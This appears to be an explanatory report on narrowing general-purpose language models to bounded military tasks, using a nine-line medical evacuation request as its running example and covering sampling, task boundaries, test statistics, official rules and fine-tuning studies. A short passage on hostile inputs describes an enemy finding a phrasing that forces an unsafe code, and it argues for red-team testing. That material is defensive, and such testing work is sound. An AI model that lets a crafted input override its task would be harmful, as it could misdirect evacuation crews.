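# Narrowing general-purpose AI models to bounded military tasks: methods, checks and costs

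## What narrowing a general-purpose model means, and why militaries do it

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text it is given. Much staff work consists of reading and writing, so one such program can summarize a manual, draft a letter, translate a message and write software. A general-purpose model is one trained on broad data that can attempt many tasks nobody specifically built or tested it for.

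Many military jobs need almost none of that range. Someone who converts a radio message into a standard form has a single task, and the people who act on the form must be able to rely on it. A job like this is a bounded task if it has a written statement of its allowed inputs, allowed outputs and what counts as correct. Narrowing is any engineering step that reduces what a general-purpose model will accept, draw on or output in a given deployment.

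Engineers could build a program for one job from scratch, and sometimes they should. The reasons to start from a general model are mostly practical. It can already interpret slang, misspellings and half-finished sentences, which hand-written rules handle badly, and many armed forces already run one.

### General assistants on military networks

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI tools, in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. All three are authorized at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest level for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data.

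Use of the portal has grown fast. The Pentagon counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million when the two newcomers arrived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Three weeks later, a senior official put the figure at more than 2 million in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million users count as "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Much of the work is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Some of it is already close to a bounded task, such as filling out travel forms, an example that a person familiar with OpenAI's side of the project gave Vincent.

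People seem to choose among the assistants based largely on personal impressions. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes a defense official who prefers Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work". This may well be good advice, but it comes from one user and includes no error rate for either model on any particular task.

Commercial models also run on classified networks. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by early September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, after the two sides fell out over contractual limits on use. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, defended using several suppliers by saying that the leading model changes every month, maybe every week. Each time a model used for a bounded task is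 replaced, testers have to establish again how the new model behaves on that task.

Besides general assistants, there are specialized models that developers have adapted to military material before soldiers use them. A public example is Scale AI's Defense Llama, a 2024 adaptation of Meta's openly available Llama 3.

### The nine-line evacuation request

Turning a casualty report into a medical evacuation request is a bounded task with no lethal purpose, and every narrowing method is at least somewhat relevant to it. A soldier or medic describes the situation by radio in their own words. Speech-recognition software transcribes the description, and a language model turns the transcript into a request with nine numbered lines. The request goes to a coordination center, which sends a helicopter or a ground ambulance.

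The nine-line format is a NATO standard. The table follows the version in the Joint Trauma System's *Interfacility Transport of Patients Between Medical Treatment Facilities*, a US military guideline dated December 12, 2025. Lines 6 and 9 have different contents in wartime and peacetime.

| Line | Content | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick-up site | Grid coordinates of 8 or 10 digits |
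| 2 | Radio contact at the site | Frequency and call sign |
| 3 | How many patients at each precedence level | A urgent; B urgent-surgical; C priority; D routine; E convenience |
| 4 | Equipment the crew must bring | A none; B hoist; C extraction equipment; D ventilator |
| 5 | How many patients of each type | L plus the number on litters; A plus the number able to sit |
| 6 (wartime) | Security of the site | N no enemy troops; P possibly enemy troops; E enemy troops, approach with caution; X enemy troops, armed escort required |
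| 6 (peacetime) | Wounds, injuries or illnesses | Free text, with serious bleeding and blood type if known |
| 7 | Marking of the site | A panels; B pyrotechnic signal; C smoke; D none; E other |
| 8 | Patient nationality and status | A US military; B US civilian; C non-US military; D non-US civilian; E enemy prisoner of war |
| 9 (wartime) | Contamination, only when applicable | C chemical; B biological; R radiological; N nuclear |
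| 9 (peacetime) | Terrain | Free text: lake, tower, ridge and so on |

Each letter's meaning depends on its line. E stands for convenience in line 3, enemy troops in line 6 and a prisoner of war in line 8. A request with the wrong letter looks as well formed as a correct one.

Publications also differ on the codes. The *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025) adds "other" to line 4, escorts to line 5 and children to line 8, and it groups coalition troops with Americans. A wounded British soldier is therefore C in line 8 under the Joint Trauma System's list and A under the handbook's. The meaning of "priority" precedence also depends on the type of transport. It means evacuation within 4 hours for helicopters and ground ambulances, but within 24 hours for the Air Force's fixed-wing evacuation flights. The Joint Trauma System prints a caution about this difference. The written statement of the task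 has to name the publication it follows, and its date, before anyone can call an output right or wrong.

Here is an invented report: "Dagger Two on 38.65, two casualties at grid 4512 7783. One urgent surgical, shot in the belly, on a litter. Other one's got a broken wrist, he can walk. Both US Army. Took fire from the treeline an hour ago, quiet since. Will pop green smoke."

Lines 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 follow almost directly. The rest are harder:

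- Line 3 needs a precedence for the man with the broken wrist, and the speaker gave none. For transfers between medical facilities, the Joint Trauma System leaves precedence to the senior medical person caring for the patient. A model that fills the gap from the injury alone is making a medical judgment in that person's place.
- Line 4 has a code for "none", but the speaker never mentioned equipment. Writing A would turn silence into a statement that the crew can leave the hoist behind.
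- Line 6 calls for a reading of "quiet since". P, possibly enemy troops, is the natural one.
- Line 9, in its wartime form, stays blank unless there is contamination. A blank can therefore mean that the site is clean or that nobody thought about it.

For gaps like these, the task must let the model abstain, either by returning "not stated" or "unknown" or by handing the report to a person. The form has no code for abstaining.

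The task also needs a written boundary, or scope. The nine lines contain little clinical detail, so medics follow them with a MIST report (mechanism of injury, injuries, signs and treatment). The *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* does not require the MIST report before a launch, so designers can reasonably leave it out of scope and limit the model to the nine lines.

### How a language model produces text

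The text given to a model is called the prompt. In the evacuation example, it contains the transcribed report and instructions about the form. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A neural network combines those numbers with its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers set during training. It then scores every token in the model's vocabulary as a candidate for the next token.

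Those weights come from two stages of training, described for diplomats in Puscas's *Large Language Models and International Security*, a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token across enormous quantities of text, mostly from the internet, and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. This stage isn't aimed at any particular task. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Developers often add a stage in which human annotators rank the model's answers, and a second model trained on those rankings guides further adjustment of the weights. By the time a military customer receives a general assistant, its developers have already fine-tuned it for helpful conversation on any subject.

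To get from scores to text, the software converts the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator or the vendor chooses. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. The whole calculation runs again for the next token, and so on until the model produces a token that marks the end.

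Suppose the model reaches line 6 of the invented report and gives a score of 2 to N, 1 to P, 0 to E and −1 to X, with everything else negligible. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, so if the same report is run many times, more than a third of the requests will contain something other than N. At a temperature of 0.5, N rises to 86% and P falls to 12%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks N every time, so if the right answer is P, the output is consistent but always wrong.

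Each chosen token also becomes part of the input for the tokens after it. The probability of a complete output $y_1 \dots y_n$ given a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(y_1 \dots y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

An early error can therefore carry into later text. If the model writes "three casualties" when the report listed two, it may well go on to account for three.

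In an ordinary single-purpose program for the same form, the user would press one of four buttons for line 6. The program's specification lists the buttons and the letter each one produces, and a reviewer can trace every path through the code and state in advance what the program will do. A language model has no line of code that connects "quiet since" with P. Any connection is spread across the weights, and nobody can yet read it from them reliably enough to certify an answer. A description of the model's size, training data and intended uses is not enough to certify one either. The operator has to run the model to see what it answers, and a result for one phrasing is only partial evidence about another.

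Johansson and Riihonen (2025), two researchers at Tampere University, asked Microsoft's Copilot assistant which military documents would benefit from summarizing. When they repeated the conversation on another day, the list had new items on it, for no reason they could see. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, they call this inconsistency a major concern for any military application. Their observation is informal and comes from an open-ended question, a handful of conversations and GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old. It shows that answers varied, but not how often a variation would have mattered. Copilot also did well when they gave it a handbook and a mission report to summarize. Newer models are far more capable, but they still produce text by drawing from a probability distribution, so greater ability does not by itself remove the variation.

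### Three meanings of "predictable"

When officers, engineers and lawyers ask for a predictable system, they can mean quite different things.

One is repeatability, which means that the same input gives the same output. Setting the temperature to zero usually achieves this, but a server that processes many users' requests together can introduce tiny rounding differences, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens. A vendor's unannounced update can change the output far more. Repeatability helps engineers investigate errors because they can reproduce the failure. It helps less in the field, because two medics will rarely describe the same scene in the same words.

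Narrowing also gives a model a known set of outputs. Line 6 in wartime must contain N, P, E or X, and software can guarantee that the receiving system never gets a paragraph of advice there instead. But the guarantee covers only the format, so an N passes even when the correct answer is P. An output with the right format but incorrect content is a valid but wrong output. For an evacuation crew, it may be worse than a malformed output, which someone would notice.

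The third is a known error rate, the share of cases in which the system gets line 6 wrong. Testers have to estimate it from a large sample of realistic reports, and the estimate's reliability depends on the sample's size and how closely it resembles real use. An error rate helps a commander decide whether to use the system at all, but it doesn't identify which of today's requests is wrong.

A program that writes N in line 6 whatever the report contains would be predictable in all three senses. It always gives the same output, it never leaves the permitted set, and its error rate is the share of pick-up sites that call for another letter. Nobody should send a helicopter based on its output. Predictability lets people plan around a system, but they still have to judge separately whether its error rate is low enough.

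### Where the six methods act

Narrowing can change what goes into the model, the weights inside it, or what comes out:

```
INPUT                 →  WEIGHTS             →  OUTPUT
casualty report          fine-tuning            constrained decoding
+ retrieved passages     distillation           validators and
                         trained refusal        guard classifiers
```

- Fine-tuning, which the vendor has already done once for general conversation, can continue on task examples such as casualty reports paired with correct requests.
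- Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher.
- Trained refusal uses examples in which the right response to an out-of-scope request, such as a question about ammunition stocks, is to decline.
- Retrieval searches a document collection and places the passages it finds in the model's input before the model answers, ideally from vetted holdings whose contents an authority has approved, dated and access-controlled.
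- Constrained decoding blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break the schema, a machine-readable statement of the fields an output must have and the values each may take.
- Output checks pass the finished text through validators, which are ordinary rule-based code, or through guard classifiers, which are trained models that judge whether a text is acceptable.

Where a method acts in the system largely determines what it can guarantee. Training shifts probabilities, so it can make a bad output rare but cannot rule it out. Retrieval gives the model better material but doesn't force the model to use it. A block on the output can be absolute, but only for conditions that someone can write as code.

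Where a method acts also determines who can use it. Changing the weights requires an open model or the vendor's cooperation. Constrained decoding and automatic checks require an API, a connection through which other software can call the model. One official complained to Vincent in September 2026 that GenAI.mil offered no API and no way to build agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. Access may vary, since in July the portal's own task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents. A unit with only the chat window can change only the input, by writing instructions and attaching documents.

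## Defining the task boundary and measuring whether a model keeps to it

A team should write down the task's boundary before it picks any of the six methods. Otherwise, the method tends to determine the boundary. For instance, a team that fine-tunes a model on whatever reports it already has will probably treat what those reports cover as the task.

### A boundary for the evacuation request

A usable task boundary specifies the permitted inputs and outputs, the sources the model may use, the actions its output may trigger and what the model returns when unsure. It also needs a rule for deciding which outputs are correct. The table shows an example boundary for a model that drafts requests for a radio operator.

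| Part of the boundary | Evacuation request |
|---|---|
| Allowed inputs | The transcript of one radio message in English that asks for evacuation from a single, stated pick-up site |
| Out of scope | Everything else, including changes to earlier requests, MIST reports and medical questions |
| Allowed outputs | Nine fields with the wartime values in the Joint Trauma System's guideline of December 12, 2025, or an abstention; no other text |
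| Permitted sources | The transcript and the guideline's list of codes |
| Permitted actions | Showing a draft to the operator, who alone can send it |
| When unsure | "Not stated" if the speaker gave no information for a field; "unknown" if the speaker did not know or the words are garbled; hand-over to the operator if the message is out of scope |
| Correct output | An answer key that two medics agree on, with a third to settle disagreements |

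For the invented report from Dagger Two, the correct draft lists one urgent-surgical patient in line 3 and "not stated" for the man with the broken wrist. Lines 4 and 9 are also "not stated", and line 6 is P. The operator then has to radio back or decide what to do about each gap.

Someone else could reasonably choose a different boundary. A narrower boundary is easier to test but leaves more work to people. This one stops the model from guessing the second man's precedence from his injury, even though a current model might guess well. It also excludes messages about casualties at several sites, which may be when the operator most needs help.

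The actions a model is permitted to take largely determine how serious its mistakes are. An operator who notices a wrong code in a draft can fix it in a few seconds, while the same code could waste a flight if software launched the helicopter automatically. But an operator who has seen 200 correct drafts in a row may stop reading them closely, so the team shouldn't assume that the operator will catch every error.

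### A claim that a test can refute

A tester can check a claim about the model if it specifies the inputs, the error and the maximum error rate, as in "On in-scope messages recorded over field radios, fewer than 1% of the model's drafts describe the pick-up site as safer than the answer key does." No test result could contradict "The model is reliable enough for evacuation requests", because it doesn't define "reliable enough".

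Safety-critical engineering relies on claims of this kind. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. They compare it with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. For the same reason, they reject general benchmarks as evidence that a model is fit for a military job. This part of their argument also applies to stronger models. A stronger model may well fill in the form better, but its error rate on the form is unknown until someone measures it.

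Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks that it does its job where people will use it. A model that copies the grid reference from the transcript passes verification, even if the speech-recognition software transcribed it incorrectly. A trial with real radios and a real coordination center would expose the problem.

Someone has to choose the 1% limit in the claim. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that acceptable risk is a matter for public deliberation and that developers shouldn't set it themselves. For a single form, this at least means that the medical command should set the limit before the test, because a team that has just measured 1.4% will easily find reasons to accept 2%.

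The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, allows a team to argue that an AI system is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. But Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a measure of risk, because AI systems fail in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures. For the evacuation request, comparing the model with human operators seems useful if the comparison covers each kind of error separately. A tired operator may leave line 4 blank, which prompts someone to ask for the code, whereas a model may enter a plausible but wrong code that no one questions.

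### What official rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is the best-known American rule, but it excludes systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't cover the evacuation model. For weapons with autonomous functions, it requires realistic testing that gives enough confidence that they will work as expected against adversaries who adapt. It also restates the Pentagon's principle that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them, which comes close to requiring a written boundary. The directive leaves officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability separately, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it has no specific testing protocols for AI.

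The directive's text dates from January 25, 2023. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days, or by early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one.

The Pentagon's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has the same gap. It sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems but excludes generative AI, which includes language models that draft requests, until test procedures for it mature. The manual is still a good source of methods. It calls for an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data, includes erroneous inputs and stays hidden from the developers. It also requires testers to record how often a system performs unintended tasks.

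Other American guidance is supplementary. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports testing during development. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) used a fictional targeting program to examine the Pentagon's rules for buying software. It found that the specific expectations for testing AI came from extra guidance from the Pentagon's AI office, and that the core testing rules did not fully include them.

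JSP 936 applies to a British evacuation model because it covers every defence project that includes AI. Its central term is the operational design domain, the environment in which a system has shown acceptable performance. Teams must test across that domain, including its edges, and show that the system behaves safely on inputs outside it. They must also keep training, test and verification data separate. The public version, V1.1 of November 2024, is in many ways an "aiming point", according to its cover note, because many supporting tools are still in development. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026.

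JSP 936 asks for "meaningful measures of acceptable performance" without naming them, so a team that narrows a model has to choose its own.

### Five measures

Suppose testers give the system 1,000 in-scope messages and 200 out-of-scope ones. The system declines 40 of the in-scope messages and attempts the other 960. Of the 960 outputs, 10 break the schema and 950 are valid. Of the valid outputs, 912 match the answer key and 38 do not.

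| Measure | Definition | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Share of in-scope inputs that get a fully correct output, including "not stated" where the key has it | 912 of 1,000, or 91.2% |
| In-scope acceptance | Share of in-scope inputs that the system attempts | 960 of 1,000, or 96% |
| Out-of-scope refusal | Share of out-of-scope inputs that the system declines or hands over | 190 of 200, or 95% |
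| Valid but wrong rate | Share of valid outputs with incorrect content | 38 of 950, or 4% |
| Capability cost | Performance lost, inside or outside the task, because of a narrowing step | 1.8 percentage points inside the task, if the model scored 93% before the step |

Any one of these measures is easy to satisfy alone, since a system can get perfect out-of-scope refusal by declining everything or perfect in-scope acceptance by attempting everything. The valid-but-wrong rate probably matters most to an evacuation crew, because those requests look like correct ones.

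Measuring how much capability a model loses requires testing it on the same inputs before and after the change. Forcing a model into a fixed format, for example, can make its answers tidier but worse. Losing the ability to write software doesn't affect the evacuation task, but it matters if the unit also uses the model for software.

Accuracy figures also depend on whether testers count lines or whole forms. If a model gets each of the nine lines right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole form right only $0.99^9$, or about 91%, of the time. A vendor could honestly quote either number. Errors differ in severity, so testers should count wrong grid references and understated threats separately from a wrong smoke code.

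### What a clean test run supports

Suppose a tester runs $n$ messages and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is $p$, and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The tester can then work out how high $p$ would have to be for a clean run to have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

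This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With 300 clean trials it is about 1%, and with 3,000 it is about 0.1%. If the true rate were 1%, a run of 300 clean trials would happen about 4.9% of the time. (This is a statement about how surprising the test result would be. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the system is good enough.)

Industrial safety engineers grade protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL). Khlaaf and Myers West list the range of failure probabilities for each level, and the last column adds the number of trials without a failure that would support the upper limit of each range.

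| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

These grades also require evidence about a system's design and development, so a run without failures is not enough to qualify. But the table gives a rough idea of the work involved in testing. If two medics each need ten minutes per message to write the answer key, 3,000 messages take 1,000 hours of their combined time.

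Several common practices weaken the bound:

- **Tolerating a failure.** One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. The team would need about 475 trials with a single failure to support 1%.
- **Testing again on the same messages.** If the developers fix that failure and rerun the same 300 messages, a clean result no longer supports 1%, because they changed the system to suit those messages. They need new ones, which is a good reason to hide the independent test set from them.
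- **Counting near-copies.** Three hundred messages that a writer produced by rewording 30 originals are not 300 independent trials. If the model's failures depend on the situation described, the bound may be closer to 3/30, or 10%.
- **Averaging over rare cases.** If only 15 of the 300 messages mention contamination, the bound for those messages is about 20%. Testers can add more of them, but then they have to weight the results by how often each kind of message occurs in the field.

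The answer key also limits how accurately testers can measure errors. If the medics disagree about phrases like "quiet since" in 3% of messages, a measured error rate of 0.1% for line 6 would mean very little.

### Field inputs and hostile inputs

The 3/n bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. A model might get 0.5% of clear messages wrong and 20% of messages sent over a bad radio link. If 2% of the test messages come over bad links, the overall error rate is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 0.9%. If heavy jamming during a battle raised that share to 40%, the same model's error rate would be 8.3%.

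More trials from the same source won't help, because they only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) warns that operational conditions can differ from those in field tests, which can undermine assurance arguments based on testing alone. JSP 936 requires continued monitoring of the operating environment after a system enters service. For the evacuation model, that could mean tracking audio quality, message length and the share of "unknown" fields, and sending messages to the operator unprocessed when those figures move outside the tested range.

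An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the inputs. Suppose one phrasing in a million makes the model write N in line 6 whatever else the message contains. A test of 3,000 randomly drawn messages would miss it 99.7% of the time. Someone with a captured radio and a copy of the model could use it repeatedly after finding it once. Because random testing estimates average behavior rather than the worst case an attacker looks for, testers need people who actively try to break the system. Even then, a failed attack shows only that those people did not succeed with the time and methods they had.

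JSP 936 asks teams to plan for hostile inputs that push a system outside its domain, and to consider whether it should stop safely or keep operating. An evacuation system that just stops leaves a casualty waiting, so it should probably pass the recording straight to the operator, who can fill in the form by hand.

### Eighty outputs and countless inputs

Testers can check some parts of the system completely. Lines 4, 6 and 7 have four, four and five codes, so if each line takes a single code, there are 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 combinations. Adding "not stated" and "unknown" to each line makes 6 × 6 × 7 = 252. A script can send all of them to the receiving software in moments and confirm that the software displays the right meaning each time. Because this tests every combination, the result needs no confidence level.

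The script checks how the software handles each code, but not whether the model chose the right code for a message. It also becomes impractical once line 1 is included, because an eight-digit grid has 100 million possible values. Rule-based code can check a grid's format, but it cannot determine the casualty's location from the format.

There are far too many possible inputs for any such check. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{188}$ messages of 40 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still too numerous to list. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

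Combinatorial testing, one of the methods in Manual 5000.101, is a partial substitute. Testers describe messages by a few factors, such as audio quality, number of patients, enemy activity, marking and the order of the information. Five factors with four values each have 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen messages can include every pair of values at least once. This is an efficient way to find failures caused by two conditions occurring together. But it covers only the factors the testers thought of, and only a few of the ways a frightened person might phrase each one.

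### Different answers to the same message

These counts are harder to interpret if the same message can produce different drafts. Rounding differences on shared servers can cause this even at a temperature of zero.

The differences arise because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so the order of additions can change a total. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model's scores come from many additions, which the hardware splits into groups and runs in parallel. On many servers the grouping depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time, so the same message can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet hours.

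This usually doesn't change the text. The answers it does change are likely to be borderline ones, such as a line 6 where N and P score almost the same, and an operator would most want consistency in those cases. Engineers can remove this source of variation by fixing the order of the additions regardless of the server's load, though this usually slows the model. They also need to keep the model, software and hardware unchanged.

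To measure the variation that remains, testers have to repeat runs without changing anything. These repeats also provide a baseline for comparisons. If two prompts differ in accuracy by one point, and the same prompt also varies by one point between runs, testers cannot conclude from the comparison that either prompt is better.

Repeated runs can also catch failures that a single run misses. If a message produces a wrong draft in 20% of runs, five independent runs have a 67% chance of showing the failure at least once. Repeats cannot replace a variety of messages, however. Running 60 messages five times each gives 300 results, but if failures depend mainly on the message, finding no failures supports an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate, not the 1% that 300 independent results would support.

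## Fine-tuning a model on military material

The best-documented military language models are general-purpose models trained further on doctrine, manuals and defense news. The US Army's Research and Analysis Center took up the idea in 2022, after a small open model that summarized reports for its analysts handled Army jargon poorly. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes the resulting models.

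Fine-tuning can make a model considerably more accurate on military subjects, but it does not confine the model to them. Fine-tuning adds to a model whose weights already hold what it learned from the internet, so the model can still answer questions about other subjects. In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, an Army program manager wrongly claims that a fine-tuned model "only knows what we want it to know" because its training data is curated.

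### The three stages

A complete procedure has three stages, though many teams skip one or two of them.

Continued pretraining uses the same next-token prediction as the model's original training, but on a new collection of documents. Engineers convert the documents to plain text, remove duplicates and tables of contents, and split the rest into passages. This stage uses no questions or answers. A model with no other training can continue a paragraph of a field manual but does not reliably follow instructions.

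Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of prompts and correct responses, such as the transcript of a radio message and the request that two medics agreed on. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1 \dots y_n$ are the tokens of the correct response, the training software tries to minimize the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the correct response, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of each adjustment. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch.

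Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), has the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the better response, $y^-$ is the worse one, and $p_0$ is the probability the model gave a response before this stage. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far training moves the model from its starting point. The loss falls when the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. For the report from Dagger Two, a pair could be a request with "not stated" in line 4 and an otherwise identical request with A, for "none".

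### What the supervised loss rewards

In the earlier example for line 6, the model gave N a probability of 64%, P 24%, E 9% and X 3%. If the answer key has P, that token adds $-\ln 0.24$, or about 1.43, to the loss. If training raises the probability of P to 90%, the token adds about 0.11.

The calculation uses only the probability of the correct token, so it gives the same result whether the other 10% is on N, which means there are no enemy troops, or on X, which means an armed escort is needed. Those errors have very different consequences for a helicopter crew. A team that wants training to reflect the difference has to add it, for instance by giving some examples more weight.

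The loss also rewards matching the people who labeled the data, including their disagreements and bad habits. If 1,000 training reports describe the enemy in much the same way, and the labelers wrote P for 700 of them and N for 300, the model gets the lowest average loss by assigning a probability of 70% to P and 30% to N. If the labelers always wrote A in line 4 when nobody mentioned equipment, a well-trained model will do the same. Old evacuation requests are therefore risky training data unless someone relabels them with "not stated" where the speaker gave no information.

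Training can make a wrong token very unlikely but can't reduce its probability to zero, because the formula that converts scores into probabilities gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability. DPO has the same limitation. It also compares only the responses in its pairs, so a bad response that appears in no pair has no direct effect on the loss.

### Full and low-rank updates

A full update can change every weight in the model. This takes a lot of memory because the software has to store several numbers for each weight during training.

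A low-rank update leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the software uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns and $r = 16$, the addition has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original, or 0.8%. A variant called QLoRA also stores the original weights at lower precision. Ruiz and Sell note that it lets researchers train a model with 70 billion weights, which would take up about 280 gigabytes at full precision, on consumer graphics cards with little loss of performance.

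A military unit can store a low-rank update as a small separate file and remove it to restore the original model exactly. But while the update is in place, it affects the model's response to every input, including those outside the task, and training fewer parameters doesn't reduce the range of things the model can write.

### SALUTE

The most detailed public test of all three stages comes from South Korea. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion weights that had been pre-trained but not tuned for conversation. The researchers work at two universities and at Hanwha Systems, a defense company that provided most of the funding.

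The researchers began with 8,119 public US military and government documents. After removing duplicates, they had language models score 15,000 passages on military usefulness and on how clean the text was, then trained a small model to predict the scores for the rest. They dropped the lowest-scoring 15%, which left a corpus of about 107 million tokens. When they dropped 30% instead, the fine-tuned model did worse on military questions than with no filtering, perhaps because the stricter filter removed useful material.

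For supervised fine-tuning, a larger Qwen model generated about 255,000 question-answer pairs. Nearly two-thirds came from defense news and press releases, and the rest from doctrine. For the preference stage, the same model generated worse versions of about 19,000 answers, making them incomplete, too general, poorly supported or confused. Park and colleagues updated all the weights. The final training runs took about three days on two or three Nvidia B200 processors, not counting the time needed to create the data.

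Their military test has 973 multiple-choice questions and 2,638 open-ended ones, which another language model graded. They also gave the model general tests of knowledge, truthfulness, science and mathematics. The last column of the table shows each model's average score on the five general tests they gave to every model.

| Model | Military, multiple choice (%) | Military, open-ended (0–100) | General average, as published | General average, same five tests |
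|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| After continued pretraining | 78.5 | 60.7 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 85.1 | 63.5 | 61.7 | 61.1 |
| After preference optimization | 86.0 | 64.5 | 64.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, the developer's own tuned version | 77.3 | 55.2 | 63.5 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 72.3 | 82.4 | 82.0 |

The finished model, Salute-LLM, scored 14 points higher on the multiple-choice questions than the untuned base model it started from, closing more than two-thirds of the gap with GPT-5. This comparison somewhat overstates the practical benefit, because few people would deploy an untuned base model. Salute-LLM scored about 9 points higher than the developer's own tuned version.

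The doctrine corpus's contribution is less clear. When Park and colleagues skipped continued pretraining but kept the other two stages, the model still got 84.6% of the multiple-choice questions right. The 1.4-point difference from the model trained with all three stages could be chance, since the sampling error on 973 questions is about 1.1 points for a single model. A team with a limited budget would probably do better to spend it on good question-answer pairs first.

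The test also resembles the training data, because the same larger model wrote both sets of questions from the same list of question types. Park and colleagues kept the test's 1,200 source passages out of training, so Salute-LLM could not have memorized them, but it may still have benefited from practice with that style of question. Two people with defense experience graded a sample of 100 open-ended answers and also preferred Salute-LLM, giving it 62.8 points out of 100 against 55.4 for the developer's tuned version. This makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

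Five practitioners from a defense company checked 400 of the test questions, and all 400 passed. But a question could pass even if every practitioner marked it as failing one criterion, including freedom from factual errors. This matters when scores are high, because some of a model's remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key.

Park and colleagues also tested the developer's tuned version with passages from a document search and no further training. It scored 80.9%, about 5 points below Salute-LLM. To keep the comparison fair, they removed the source passages for the test questions from the search index. A unit whose index contains the right manual could get much better results from retrieval.

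### Forgetting and replay

The general average fell during the first two stages because the same weights support many abilities. An adjustment that improves answers about doctrine can make answers about chemistry worse, an effect engineers call forgetting. If the training data contain no chemistry, the loss does not rise when those answers get worse, so training does not correct them.

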